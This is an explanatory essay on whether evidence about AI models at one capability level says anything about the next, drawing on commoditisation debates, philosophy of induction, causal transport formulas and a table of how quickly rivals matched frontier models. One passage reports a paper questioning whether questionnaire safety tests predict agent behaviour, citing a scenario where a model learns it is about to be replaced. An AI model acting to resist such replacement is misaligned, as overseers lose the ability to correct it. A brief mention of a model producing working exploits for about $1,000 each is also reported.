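# Does evidence about one level of AI capability tell us anything about the next?

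## What does it mean to say that evidence holds only at one level of capability?

People often judge future AI models by the ones they can already use. They see several companies selling chatbots of about equal quality at falling prices, or a new release that seems hardly better than the last, and expect the same of later models. A common reply accepts the observation but limits it to models at that level. When one person says "models are a commodity," for example, another answers, "GPT-4-level models are." GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. The second speaker means that cheap substitutes for GPT-4 are little evidence of how expensive or rare a much more capable model would be. The general form of this reply, which we can call the level-relative objection, is that an observation made at one level of AI capability is little or no evidence about a higher level.

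Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, thinks that companies can swap one AI model for another. In *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) asked him whether that would matter less once a single model knew how to do every job in the economy and its rivals did not. Nadella conceded, in an answer quoted in the forum post *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI*, that the contest would be over if only one model were deployed everywhere, saw all the data and kept learning from it. But he said that this is not the case "in the world today", and that customers use several models in coding, for instance. Both men could be right, because Nadella based his answer on existing models and Patel was asking about one that did not exist.

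### The objection in full

Written out step by step, the objection looks like this:

1. People observed something (say, that rival models are interchangeable) among models at capability level L.
2. The conclusion they draw concerns models at a higher level, M.
3. Something that matters to the outcome differs between L and M.
4. If something that matters to the outcome differs between two levels, an observation at one is no evidence, or weak evidence, about the other.
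5. So the observation at L is no evidence, or weak evidence, about M.

In conversation, people usually state 1 and 2 and jump to 5. They leave out premise 3, and the argument fails without it. Any two models differ in many ways, most of them irrelevant to price or usefulness, so "that was a weaker model" is a reason to discount an observation only if the extra strength changes something that matters.

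In Patel's question, that something seems to be learning on the job. A commenter under *Microsoft's CEO Satya Nadella says he doesn't believe in AGI* noted that nobody would staff the whole economy with copies of one clever person, and guessed that Patel expects continual learning to make AI different. Kyars (2026) says that a slightly smarter model is worth a great deal to a company if it can automate a process that used to need an engineer on $150,000 a year. *Model commoditization and product moats*, an Interconnects newsletter essay from early 2024, reported that many developers had reached similar levels and warned that this might not last as training costs rose. These are all factual claims about a higher level, and a person could accept one and reject the others.

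If the objection succeeds, it removes a reason to expect level M to become a commodity, but people sometimes mistake it for a reason to expect the opposite. Someone who thinks the next model will earn monopoly profits still has to argue for that separately.

### How to draw a level

A capability level is a range of AI ability, defined by what the models in it can do. Levels have no natural boundaries, so whoever makes the argument has to choose where each one starts and ends.

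The quickest way to define a level of capability is to name a familiar model and include every model that is about as good. A 2024 Interconnects essay used this method to report that almost anyone could train a GPT-2-level model for around $1,000 in a few hours of computing, that many groups had reproduced GPT-3, and that four "GPT4 class" models had come out since mid-February. Even these four required an intermediate level, because the essay put one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3, closer to GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

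A score allows finer bands. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single number per model. It does so because a single benchmark has a short life. Within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate, models tend to score so close to the maximum that the test can no longer separate them. The index joins old tests to new ones by way of the models that took both, using the formula

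$$\text{performance}(m,b)=\sigma(\alpha_b\,[C_m-D_b])$$

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The curve is flat far from that point, near 0% well below it and near 100% well above it.

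Because of these flat stretches, one test cannot distinguish every level of capability. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, GPT-4 scored 92% and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B scored 91% in Epoch AI's data, so the test barely separates them even though they are nearly six ECI points apart. The OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, clearly separates GPT-4, which scored 1%, from GPT-5, which scored 91% at its high setting. But because GPT-4 is already close to zero, the test shows almost nothing about differences among models below it.

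ECI scores are meaningful only relative to each other. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. According to Epoch AI, the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

If one level covers scores from 145 to 150, the scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* place models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in it, with xAI's Grok 4 at 147.4. Raising the lower edge to 149 would exclude Grok 4, so the level would have one fewer competitor even though no model had changed. The data don't show where the edge belongs, because the uncertainty range for Grok 4 runs from 144.6 to almost 150.

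Another way to define levels is by the length of task a model can handle. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that the model completes half the time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that coding agents can reliably finish some tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Epoch AI reports that when the ECI launched, a gain of five points went with about a doubling of METR's horizon, so a band ten points wide would cover about a fourfold range in task length.

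None of these methods captures everything. Bengio and colleagues call present abilities "jagged" because leading systems answer expert-level science questions but miscount the objects in a picture. Two models can share an ECI score and still be poor substitutes for each other in a particular job. The observer also sets the width of the bands and could make them so narrow that every new release has its own level, which would affect any later count of levels.

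### Commodities and stalls

Commoditisation is the process by which rival products, such as corn or crude oil, become interchangeable and compete mainly on price. *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously* (Kannegieter, 2025) describes two ways this could happen to frontier models. Open models could catch up with proprietary ones, or competing firms could keep matching each other's advances. Either way, no firm could keep a performance lead that sets its product apart. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, also limit prices. IMD's *AI keeps getting cheaper, your bill keeps going up* explains that no vendor can charge much for a capability that customers can run on their own hardware.

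A falling price is weaker evidence of commoditisation than it looks, because even a firm with no rivals could pass on some of its efficiency gains to customers. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, attribute much of the fall in AI prices to such gains. They base their own case for commoditisation on frontier models being interchangeable, since the models perform alike, benchmarks make this easy to see, and customers can switch supplier with very little effort.

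Stagnation is a lack of visible improvement, and people who say that AI has stalled may mean any of three things. One is that benchmark scores are flattening. Tunguz argues from this in *What happens when model performance asymptotes* that the value in selling models should soon collapse, because a free model will be as good as a paid one.

A second sense is usefulness to users. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, illustrates it with an imagined tax authority looking for fraud. Existing models can already do much of the analysis, but officials must justify every adverse decision in law and face appeals. These requirements slow the work, so a better model helps only a little. The third sense is economic effect. The same essay cites the Stanford AI Index 2026, which found AI agents handling a single-digit share of activity in nearly all business functions.

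These can easily change independently of one another. Test scores can rise while office work stays the same, and a business can get steadily more out of a model that has not improved. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Velikov summarises a related point by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (not the Kapur of *Up the Stack*), that methods, applications and adoption advance on different timescales and that public discussion conflates them.

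### One level, or whichever is highest

"GPT-4-level ability is now cheap" is a fixed-level claim because it concerns one named level. "Every new frontier model is soon matched" is a moving-frontier claim because it concerns whichever model is best at the time, and therefore a succession of levels. "Models are a commodity" could mean either, so people who argue about it often have different claims in mind.

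Nadella's remarks show the ambiguity. In March 2025 he said that "the models are getting commoditized". A little over a year later he warned of a world where a few models take all the value, and The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems..."* presents this as a loss of confidence. The two remarks are compatible if the first was about the models of early 2025, but if it was about frontier models in general, he seems to have changed his mind.

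*Things we learned about LLMs in 2024* (Willison, 2024) makes a plain fixed-level claim when it declares the "GPT-4 barrier" thoroughly broken. In the extract reprinted in OODA Loop's *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison counts 18 organisations with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. A reader could accept all of this and still expect models at the next level to stay scarce for a decade, because the count implies nothing about the next level without a premise linking the two. The count is also specific to its date, since a year earlier Willison had written that no other lab had produced anything better than GPT-4.

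Nadella has also made the moving-frontier claim. MBI Deep Dives' *Nadella's truth* quotes him as saying that there will "always" be a fairly capable open-source model, and that it would take only one copy to commoditise a company's leading model. Narayanan and Kapur likewise observe that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all stayed on the frontier, and they expect it to remain competitive.

"The next level will be higher" is too weak a reply to claims like these, because GPT-4 was a higher level than GPT-3 and others matched it anyway. To fill in premise 3, the objector now has to name something that stayed the same, or made little difference, through the earlier steps but will make a large difference at the next one. This is much harder, though Patel's continually learning model is at least an attempt.

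Claims of stagnation divide in the same way. The single-digit figure for AI agents is a fixed-level claim because it describes what businesses had done with the models available by then. Garicano and Saa-Requejo make a broader claim, meant to hold for one release after another, that in most applications replacing a six-month-old model with the newest release adds little compared with reorganising the work. TMLS Insights' *Models are plateauing, Capabilities are becoming a commodity* makes a moving-frontier claim about the technology itself.

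Claims that AI progress has stalled often accompany forecasts of commoditisation, because a stall is one of the main reasons to expect a price war. *Unit economics vs the singularity* argues that if progress slows, AI companies could end up competing on price, since customers can switch easily and rivals can train their own models on a leader's outputs. If scores have merely paused at one level of capability, a forecast based on that pause applies only to that level.

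A moving-frontier claim can be broader than the evidence behind it. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* concluded in July 2026 that frontier intelligence would look more like a commodity, after Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot had all released competitive, cheaper models within eight days. The conclusion is about the frontier in general, but eight days of releases are an observation at one level, so the level-relative objection applies almost as it would to a fixed-level claim. The sequence from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is better support, though it covers only three levels. Bersin's *Are Frontier Models Becoming A Commodity?* (2026) draws instead on the relational database market of the 1990s. Since that evidence doesn't come from any observed level of AI capability, an objector has to argue that AI models are unlike databases.

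A moving-frontier claim can also favour the leading labs. Kyars holds that open models reliably match the previous generation but stay one step behind the newest. On that view, each level becomes a commodity only after it stops being the frontier, so customers who need the best available model always pay a premium. Anyone who says "models always become commodities" therefore needs to specify whether they mean that every level eventually does or that the top level already has. How long open models lag behind then matters a great deal, and that is an empirical question.

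### Who uses the objection

People with quite different expectations of AI argue that evidence holds only at one level of capability. Kyars uses something like this objection to defend the labs' revenues, and Patel uses it to suggest that a sufficiently capable model would upset the market Nadella describes. Narayanan and Kapur make a similar objection to both sides of the argument over an AI bubble. In their view, critics extrapolate from the labs' present losses and boosters from their early profits, and both mistake a transitional period for the settled state of the industry. Their objection ties evidence to a stage in the market's development rather than a level of capability. They also consider whether a "capability discontinuity" could upend the competitive landscape, and call this highly implausible.

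The objection can be raised against forecasts of progress as easily as against forecasts of a stall. Someone who doubts that AI will keep improving can say that past gains came while data and energy were still plentiful, while someone who expects a sudden acceleration can say that they came before AI systems did much AI research. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress will stall, suddenly accelerate, or continue at its present rate between now and 2030. A person who fears advanced AI can also apply the objection to safety, saying that if today's models have done little damage, that may be because there is still a lot they can't do.

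## What must two levels have in common for evidence to carry over?

The level-relative objection holds only if the two levels differ in some way relevant to the outcome, a premise people usually leave out. Philosophers of science have long studied how to tell which differences are relevant. Their standard examples involve emeralds, laboratory rats and drug trials, but the same reasoning applies to AI models.

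### Why a perfect record is not enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that no argument could show that inferences from past cases to new ones won't lead us astray, and he attributed our reliance on them to habit. This doesn't help someone who raises the level-relative objection. If Hume's doubt is a reason to ignore GPT-4 when thinking about later models, it is equally a reason to ignore every past sunrise when thinking about tomorrow. The objector wants to reject one inference and keep the rest, so they need a way to distinguish it from the others.

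In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman considered when evidence about one case supports a conclusion about others. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some reason to think all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no reason to think the other men there are too. Both inferences go from one case to all cases, so their form can't explain why only the one about copper is reasonable.

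Goodman made the problem worse by inventing the word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time t, or if it is blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. Past cases alone support "all emeralds are green" exactly as well as "all emeralds are grue". But an emerald first examined after t can't be both green and grue.

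Suppose rivals have matched every frontier model within a year of its release. These models all fit the rule "matched within a year", but they also fit the rule "matched within a year if released before 2027, and otherwise not". The two rules give opposite forecasts for a model released in 2027, and no earlier case can show which is right. The same problem arises if the second rule uses a capability level, M, that no model has reached, instead of a date. Under that rule, rivals match every model below M within a year, and no model at M or above.

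Goodman argued against banning rules that mention a date or a cut-off, because whether a rule mentions one depends on the language we start with. Let "bleen" mean the reverse of "grue", so that a thing is bleen if it is examined before t and is blue, or is not examined before t and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise, so they would find "green" suspicious because its definition mentions a date.

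Goodman's own solution was to prefer words with a longer history of use in predictions, a property he called entrenchment. People have made far more predictions with "green" than with "grue", so when two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, Goodman would choose the one about green. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (2022) argues that this solution is inadequate. Entrenchment is also an awkward test for AI, because phrases like "GPT-4 level" are only a few years old and observers choose where each level begins.

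A more practical reason to reject the 2027 rule is that nothing we know of about New Year's Day would stop rivals from catching up. A cut-off at level M is slightly less arbitrary, since higher capability might bring higher training costs or greater secrecy. But until the objector names such an obstacle, the rule about M is no better supported than the rule about 2027.

### The extrapolator's circle

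After identifying a cause, we still have to find out whether it operates in the same way at the higher level, which we may know very little about. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), mostly with examples from biology and social science, where researchers study one population (rats, say) to learn about a target population (humans) that they can't experiment on.

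The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think it doesn't. Steel calls this simple induction. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this policy, oddly, makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know, because we are aware of fewer differences.

If we ask instead for evidence that the two populations are similar, we run into what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To show that rats are a good guide to whether a substance causes cancer in humans, we seem to need to know how it acts in humans, but if we knew that, we wouldn't need the rats. Similarly, to show that competition at level M will work as it did at GPT-4's level, we seem to need to know already how competition at level M works.

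Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of causes in the study population, then compare it with the target only at the steps where the two are most likely to differ. They can often skip the early steps by checking a bottleneck, a late step that any effect on the outcome has to pass through, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there.

His main example is aflatoxins, poisons that moulds produce. They caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. People exposed to them had higher rates of liver cancer, but hepatitis B, which also causes liver cancer, was common in the same populations, and nobody could ethically run an experiment on people. Researchers instead compared how the three species metabolised the poison. The first phase was similar in all three, but in the second phase mice detoxified the poison very effectively, while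 rats and humans did not. In rats, the resulting compound also bound to DNA, and the affected cells had an unusual number of one particular kind of mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans, without having traced the whole process in a living person.

Trott reports that rats had much less of this DNA damage than the human samples did. The effect in rats might therefore be a lower bound for the effect in humans, which would make the rat result useful even if the size of the effect doesn't carry over exactly. Trott also notes that the comparison was between living rats and human cells in a dish, which might account for some of the gap.

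Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, deny that Steel has escaped the circle. They argue that the rat studies were redundant once researchers had the studies of human metabolism that the comparison relied on. This seems too strong. By their own account, the human study behind the choice of rats over mice used blood samples and did not look at clinical outcomes, so researchers still needed the rat studies to show that the process ends in cancer.

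Their complaint that people often get mechanisms wrong is harder to answer. Doctors once expected drugs that suppress extra heartbeats to prevent sudden deaths, because they thought the extra beats were a step towards those deaths. Researchers gave 1,827 heart attack patients either one of these drugs or a placebo. For two of the drugs, 4.5% of patients died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo. The drugs had set off another mechanism that nobody suspected. Checking a bottleneck is reassuring only if there is no way around it, and these doctors would have said there was none.

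Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, raises a difficulty that is more serious for AI. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some already had cancer, so the question was what had caused it. But policy-makers usually want to predict the effect of something that hasn't happened yet in the target population. Khosrowi's example is free bed nets, which prevent malaria only if people hang them properly, and in some places people use them as fishing nets instead. If nobody has handed out nets in a region, there are no data on what people there would do with them.

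Forecasting the next level of AI resembles the bed-net case. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, remark that the target population sometimes doesn't exist yet, as is usual when the target is a future AI model. Khosrowi thinks researchers can still gather some evidence, for example by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes or asking residents what they would do with a free net, although people may not report their own future behaviour reliably. AI forecasters could similarly examine the parts of the process that already exist, such as how much computing power each rival has on order.

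Pérez-González and Iranzo also note that an extrapolation is easier to block than to justify, because a single relevant difference between the two populations is enough to block it, while justifying it requires researchers to check most of the places where the populations might differ. One of their cases is a nutrition programme in Bangladesh, which Howick and colleagues describe in more detail. It copied a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, where severe malnutrition had fallen by at least 33% among children aged 6 to 24 months, but independent reviewers found little sign that the copy had any effect. The programme was aimed at mothers, but in rural Bangladesh they often didn't decide what their children ate, because men did the shopping and, in a sizeable minority of households, the mother-in-law was in charge. The children's biology was probably much the same in both places. Knowing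 in advance who did the shopping would have been a reason to doubt that the Indian result would hold in Bangladesh, though not enough by itself to predict failure.

### Adjusting for a known difference

Evidence can carry over in part. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a method for adjusting a result when two populations differ in a known way. They complain that most writing on generalisation lists "threats", or reasons a result might not generalise, and seldom states the conditions under which it would. They think this is partly because citing a threat makes a researcher look prudent, while stating an assumption invites criticism. The level-relative objection is a threat in this sense unless someone supplies the missing premise.

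In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and measure the effect of a treatment in each age group. They want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the answer is

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)$$

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is an age group. P is a probability in Los Angeles, and P* is one in New York. do(x) means that someone imposes the treatment, as in an experiment, rather than observing people who chose it for themselves. So P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of the outcome in Los Angeles when experimenters treat people in age group z, and P*(z) is the share of New Yorkers in that age group. The formula multiplies these two numbers for each age group, and Σ means that the results are added up. The total is P*(y | do(x)),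 the probability of the outcome in New York if everyone there received the treatment.

To check whether the formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim first draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. They then add a marker, S, with an arrow to every variable whose causes might work differently in the two populations. In this example, S points to age but not to the outcome. Leaving out the arrow to the outcome is a substantive assumption that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. The formula works if knowing the city gives us no further information about the outcome once we know the treatment and the age group.

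S could also point to every variable in the diagram. That would mean we had no reason to think the two populations share any mechanism, so nothing would carry over. Someone who says that advanced AI will be different in every respect takes this position. The position is consistent, but it also rules out using present evidence to argue that advanced AI will be scarce, profitable or dangerous.

The wrong choice of z can make the calculation wrong. Suppose the researchers have no data on age and use language skills as a stand-in. New Yorkers might differ in language skills because they are older, in which case the Los Angeles result needs adjusting, or because they acquire those skills at a different age, in which case it doesn't. The researchers can't tell which is true from data on skills alone. If z is instead something that the treatment changes, such as a marker of disease in the blood,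 the weights have to reflect how common each value of z is after treatment.

### An invented example

Let x be the release of a new frontier model, and let y be the event that rivals match it within a year. Let z be the compute gap, meaning how far the leading lab is ahead of its rivals in computing power. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that rivals match a new model with probability 0.9 if the gap is small and 0.3 if it is large, and that 80% of past cases had small gaps. The overall rate in the past was then

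$$0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$$

Now suppose that the chance of a small gap at the next level is only 30%. The forecast becomes

$$0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.3=0.48$$

Extending the past rate would give a forecast of 78%, and without the past cases there would be no basis for a number. The 48% forecast uses the same cases as the 78%, but weights the large-gap cases at 70% instead of 20%. Rivals in a given position are exactly as good at catching up as they were before.

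If p is the chance of a small gap, the forecast is 0.3 + 0.6p, which lies between 0.3 and 0.9. Someone who objects but accepts the two rates can't get the forecast below 0.3 by arguing about compute. They have to argue that the rates will change or that something else matters too.

This example is less secure than the New York one in several ways. New York has a census, but nobody can count the gaps at a level that doesn't exist yet, so the 30% is a forecast. The Los Angeles figures came from a randomised trial, but labs don't release models at random. If labs also published their methods in the years with small gaps, the 0.9 would partly reflect the publishing and might not last if the publishing stopped. A release might also prompt rivals to buy more chips, and we would then need to know the gap after the release, as with the marker in the blood.

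Reweighting corrects for differences in how common each value of z is, but Khosrowi points out that the effect of z can also differ between populations. Extra tuition might help pupils in one place and harm them in another, where classmates look down on those who need it. Adjusting for the number of pupils who get tuition would then be useless. In the compute example, if rivals with a small gap had only a 0.6 chance of matching the next model, the forecast would drop from 0.48 to 0.39, and forecasters could not detect the change from any record of earlier levels.

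### When the next level has no precedent

The formula needs a past rate for every value of z that could occur in the target population. Suppose the compute gap at the next level might be ten times larger than any so far. We have no past rate at which rivals matched a model across a gap that large. The level-relative objection is strongest in such a case, because the data contain nothing to reweight.

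The past cases may still be of some use. Say that the chances of a small, large and unprecedented gap are 20%, 30% and 50%, and let q be the unknown probability that rivals match a model across an unprecedented gap. The forecast is

$$0.2\times0.9+0.3\times0.3+0.5q=0.27+0.5q$$

Since q could be anything from 0 to 1, the forecast could be anything from 0.27 to 0.77. If we assume that a wider gap never makes catching up easier, q is at most 0.3 and the forecast lies between 0.27 and 0.42. Pearl and Bareinboim note that extra assumptions, such as that a relationship is monotonic (always runs in the same direction), can support further conclusions. But if an unprecedented gap is certain, the forecast is just q, which the past cases don't constrain without such an assumption.

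In medicine, for example, the drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it. Reweighting the trial results by age could not have predicted these deaths, because the trials had no patients over 65. Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger anyway, based on causal knowledge from outside the trials: the liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function.

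They also give an example where going beyond the data seems safe. If a trial excluded everyone over 60, its result probably still applies to a 61-year-old, presumably because the relevant processes in the body change slowly after 60, but it may not apply to a 90-year-old. Whether the next level of AI is more like the 61-year-old or the 90-year-old depends on which cause we have in mind and how much it will change.

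A cause can also be missing from the record because it has never varied. If no past model kept learning on the job, for instance, we can't tell from the record how much difference that would make, just as we can't learn what people do with bed nets by studying a region that has none. An objector who relies on such a cause will need other evidence.

A higher capability level affects whether rivals catch up only by changing things such as the compute gap, so z should contain those things rather than the level itself. If the gap is the only relevant thing that changes, then once we know the gap, we learn nothing more from the level, and the past rates carry over. If something else relevant changes as well, it belongs in z too. If z were the level itself, there would never be a past rate for the next level, which is new by definition, and the objection would always succeed. That would make the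 objection too strong, since it would have applied equally to GPT-4, which rivals went on to match.

The causes of behaviour can differ even when the underlying model is the same. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) discuss safety tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. They doubt that the answers are a good guide to how an AI agent will behave. An agent is the same language model connected to software that lets it use tools and take actions. For the results to carry over, they argue, behaviour would have to stay the same despite differences in inputs, outputs, interactions with the environment and internal processing. For example, a test might state in a few sentences that a company is about to replace the model, while an agent might have to infer this from many emails, chat messages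 and files. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and the question still open.

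## Have new levels of AI capability become commodities one after another?

Rivals caught up with GPT-4, but past cases are better evidence about the next one if there is also a reason to expect the pattern to continue. Narayanan and Kapur offer such a reason when they argue that price competition will turn AI models into commodities. Their argument would apply to a much more capable model just as it does to GPT-4, provided that several firms can sell such a model.

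### Why two sellers can be enough

The argument starts from a result that economists call the Bertrand paradox, after the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. Suppose two firms sell the same product, each unit costs either firm c to produce, and customers always buy from the cheaper one. If both firms charge the same price above c, they split the market. But either firm could cut its price by a cent, take all the customers and almost double its profit. The other firm then has the same reason to undercut it, and this continues until the price is c and neither firm makes a profit. The result is called a paradox because two firms are enough to bring the price as low as we would expect with hundreds.

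AI companies sell inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers' requests. They usually charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Here c is the cost of computing one more token. It excludes the cost of training the model, so a lab that sells tokens at c never recovers what it spent on training.

Narayanan and Kapur accept that firms usually find ways out of the paradox, but they think inference meets the paradox's conditions unusually well. The models are alike, and customers can switch easily. The labs have similar costs because new methods spread quickly between them. A lab can serve customers anywhere, whereas railroads often had local monopolies. The labs would also struggle to keep prices high by agreement, because models just below the frontier compete fiercely for the same customers.

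One condition, spare computing capacity, may not hold at present. A firm that has already sold all its capacity gains nothing by undercutting a rival, because it can't serve the extra customers. Narayanan and Kapur concede that there is arguably a shortage of capacity now, but they expect it to be temporary.

None of these conditions mentions a level of capability. Someone who accepts the argument for GPT-4 but rejects it for a later model therefore has to say which condition the later model will break. The obvious candidate is the first, since a new model might have no equal for a while. If customers value its extra ability at v per token, and rivals sell the older kind at cost, its maker can charge up to about

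$$p=c+v$$

before customers go back to the older models. (This assumes that a token costs the same to produce with either model.) Once a second firm matches the new model, v falls to zero and the original argument applies. The theory is therefore compatible with high prices at the frontier. How long they last depends on the catch-up lag, the time between the first model at a level and the first rival or open-weight model to match it.

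Narayanan and Kapur also draw on the history of six industries that needed expensive infrastructure: railroads, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. In the first four, the firms that built the infrastructure ended up with thin margins or failed, and most of the value went to businesses that used it. During the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and about $2 trillion of market value disappeared.

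The other two industries are partial exceptions. Cloud companies made it hard for customers to leave, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC achieved a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips, which is a reason to doubt that every frontier will become a commodity. Narayanan and Kapur report that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar blames regulation for the poor returns of railroad, electricity and telecoms companies. If he is right, those industries are weaker evidence about AI, which governments regulate much less.

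The railroads also illustrate Narayanan and Kapur's complaint that other commentators mistake a transitional period for an equilibrium. Railroad capital in America returned an estimated 15% a year through 1860, while demand exceeded capacity. Capacity later caught up, and many of the companies went bankrupt. Narayanan and Kapur think the AI labs are in a similar early phase, in which each has to keep paying for larger training runs to keep up with the others. They expect the market to settle once this race slows. Their forecast is hard to test against current profits, because they could attribute any high profit to the transition. It is easier to check how quickly rivals have matched each new level.

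### How long each level had only one supplier

The table below covers four models that each set a new level. The first three rows use scores on Epoch AI's ECI, and a later model counts as a match if it scores at least as high as the model that set the level. The fourth row uses cybersecurity tests, including those in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever recorded, from Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

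| First model at the level | First rival to match it | First open-weight model to match it | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI), 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic), 4 March 2024: 12 months | Llama 3.1 405B (Meta), 23 July 2024: 16 months | ECI score of 126.0 |
| o1 (OpenAI), 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), 25 March 2025: 3 months | Qwen3-235B Thinking (Alibaba), 25 July 2025: 7 months | ECI score of 142.8 |
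| GPT-5 (OpenAI), 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 18 November 2025: 3 months | Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot), 20 April 2026: 8 months | ECI score of 150.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic), April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI), 23 April 2026: under a month, roughly | No clear match by mid-October 2026 | Cybersecurity tests |

It took about a year for another company to match GPT-4, but only about three months each for o1 and GPT-5. Open-weight developers took longer, but their delay also shrank, from 16 months for GPT-4 to seven or eight months each for o1 and GPT-5.

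These dates are approximate. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a quarter of a point of GPT-4 in June 2024, about six weeks before Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4's score is also uncertain and could be anywhere from 121.5 to 134. Using a different set of tests can shift the date of a match by months. On the ECI, Llama 3.1 405B narrowly beat GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, in July 2024. But SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* puts the open-weight match for GPT-4o in December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 averaged 94.1 on four tests, against 95.5 for GPT-4o.

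The o1 row is the most useful one here because o1 differed from GPT-4 in method as well as ability, which in late 2024 was a reasonable ground for doubting that evidence about GPT-4's level applied to o1's. It was OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, five weeks after o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model. In an analysis from that month, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Ege Erdil describes R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

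The table does not count R1 as matching o1, because R1 scored 139.9, three points less. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so R1 may have been just as good, in which case the lag was five weeks instead of seven months. *How far behind are open models?* measures the lag from September 2024, when OpenAI released a weaker preview of o1, and finds that it was 4.3 months. All of these lags are far shorter than the one for GPT-4, so the new method did not stay exclusive for long.

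However, R1 may have been an equal only on tests. According to SemiAnalysis, people hardly used it for valuable work, though they do use newer open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and Moonshot's Kimi K3. A model puts little pressure on a competitor's price if it matches the competitor's test scores but doesn't attract its customers.

The Mythos row is the least certain. AISI mentions Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 together without saying they were equally good. Kimi K3 did better than any earlier open-weight model on hacking tests that AISI ran with its American counterpart, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was far behind the leading American models. In October, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Counting back from October gives March or April, about when Mythos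 Preview appeared. But GLM-5.3 had been available since at least August, and counting back from then gives a date before Mythos Preview.

The lack of a match so far is weak evidence that this level is different, because rivals have had less time to match the newest level than any other. A table like this one will usually have a gap in its last row. GLM-5.3 can also do considerable harm. Epoch AI found that it could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

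### What an average lag measures

Epoch AI has twice estimated how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier on average. It estimated three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. Both estimates look too short compared with the table, in which no open-weight model matched a new level in less than seven months.

Much of the difference comes from what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the latest date on which the best model in the world was not clearly better. The lag is the time since that date. To decide what is "clearly better", Epoch AI recalculates the scores from many random samples of its benchmark results. The open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations, so it can count as level with a model that is probably better.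 If Epoch AI requires the open-weight model's score to be higher, as the table above does, the average lag for 2026 rises from four months to six.

A rough calculation also supports the longer figure. Open-weight models were eight ECI points behind on average in 2026, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

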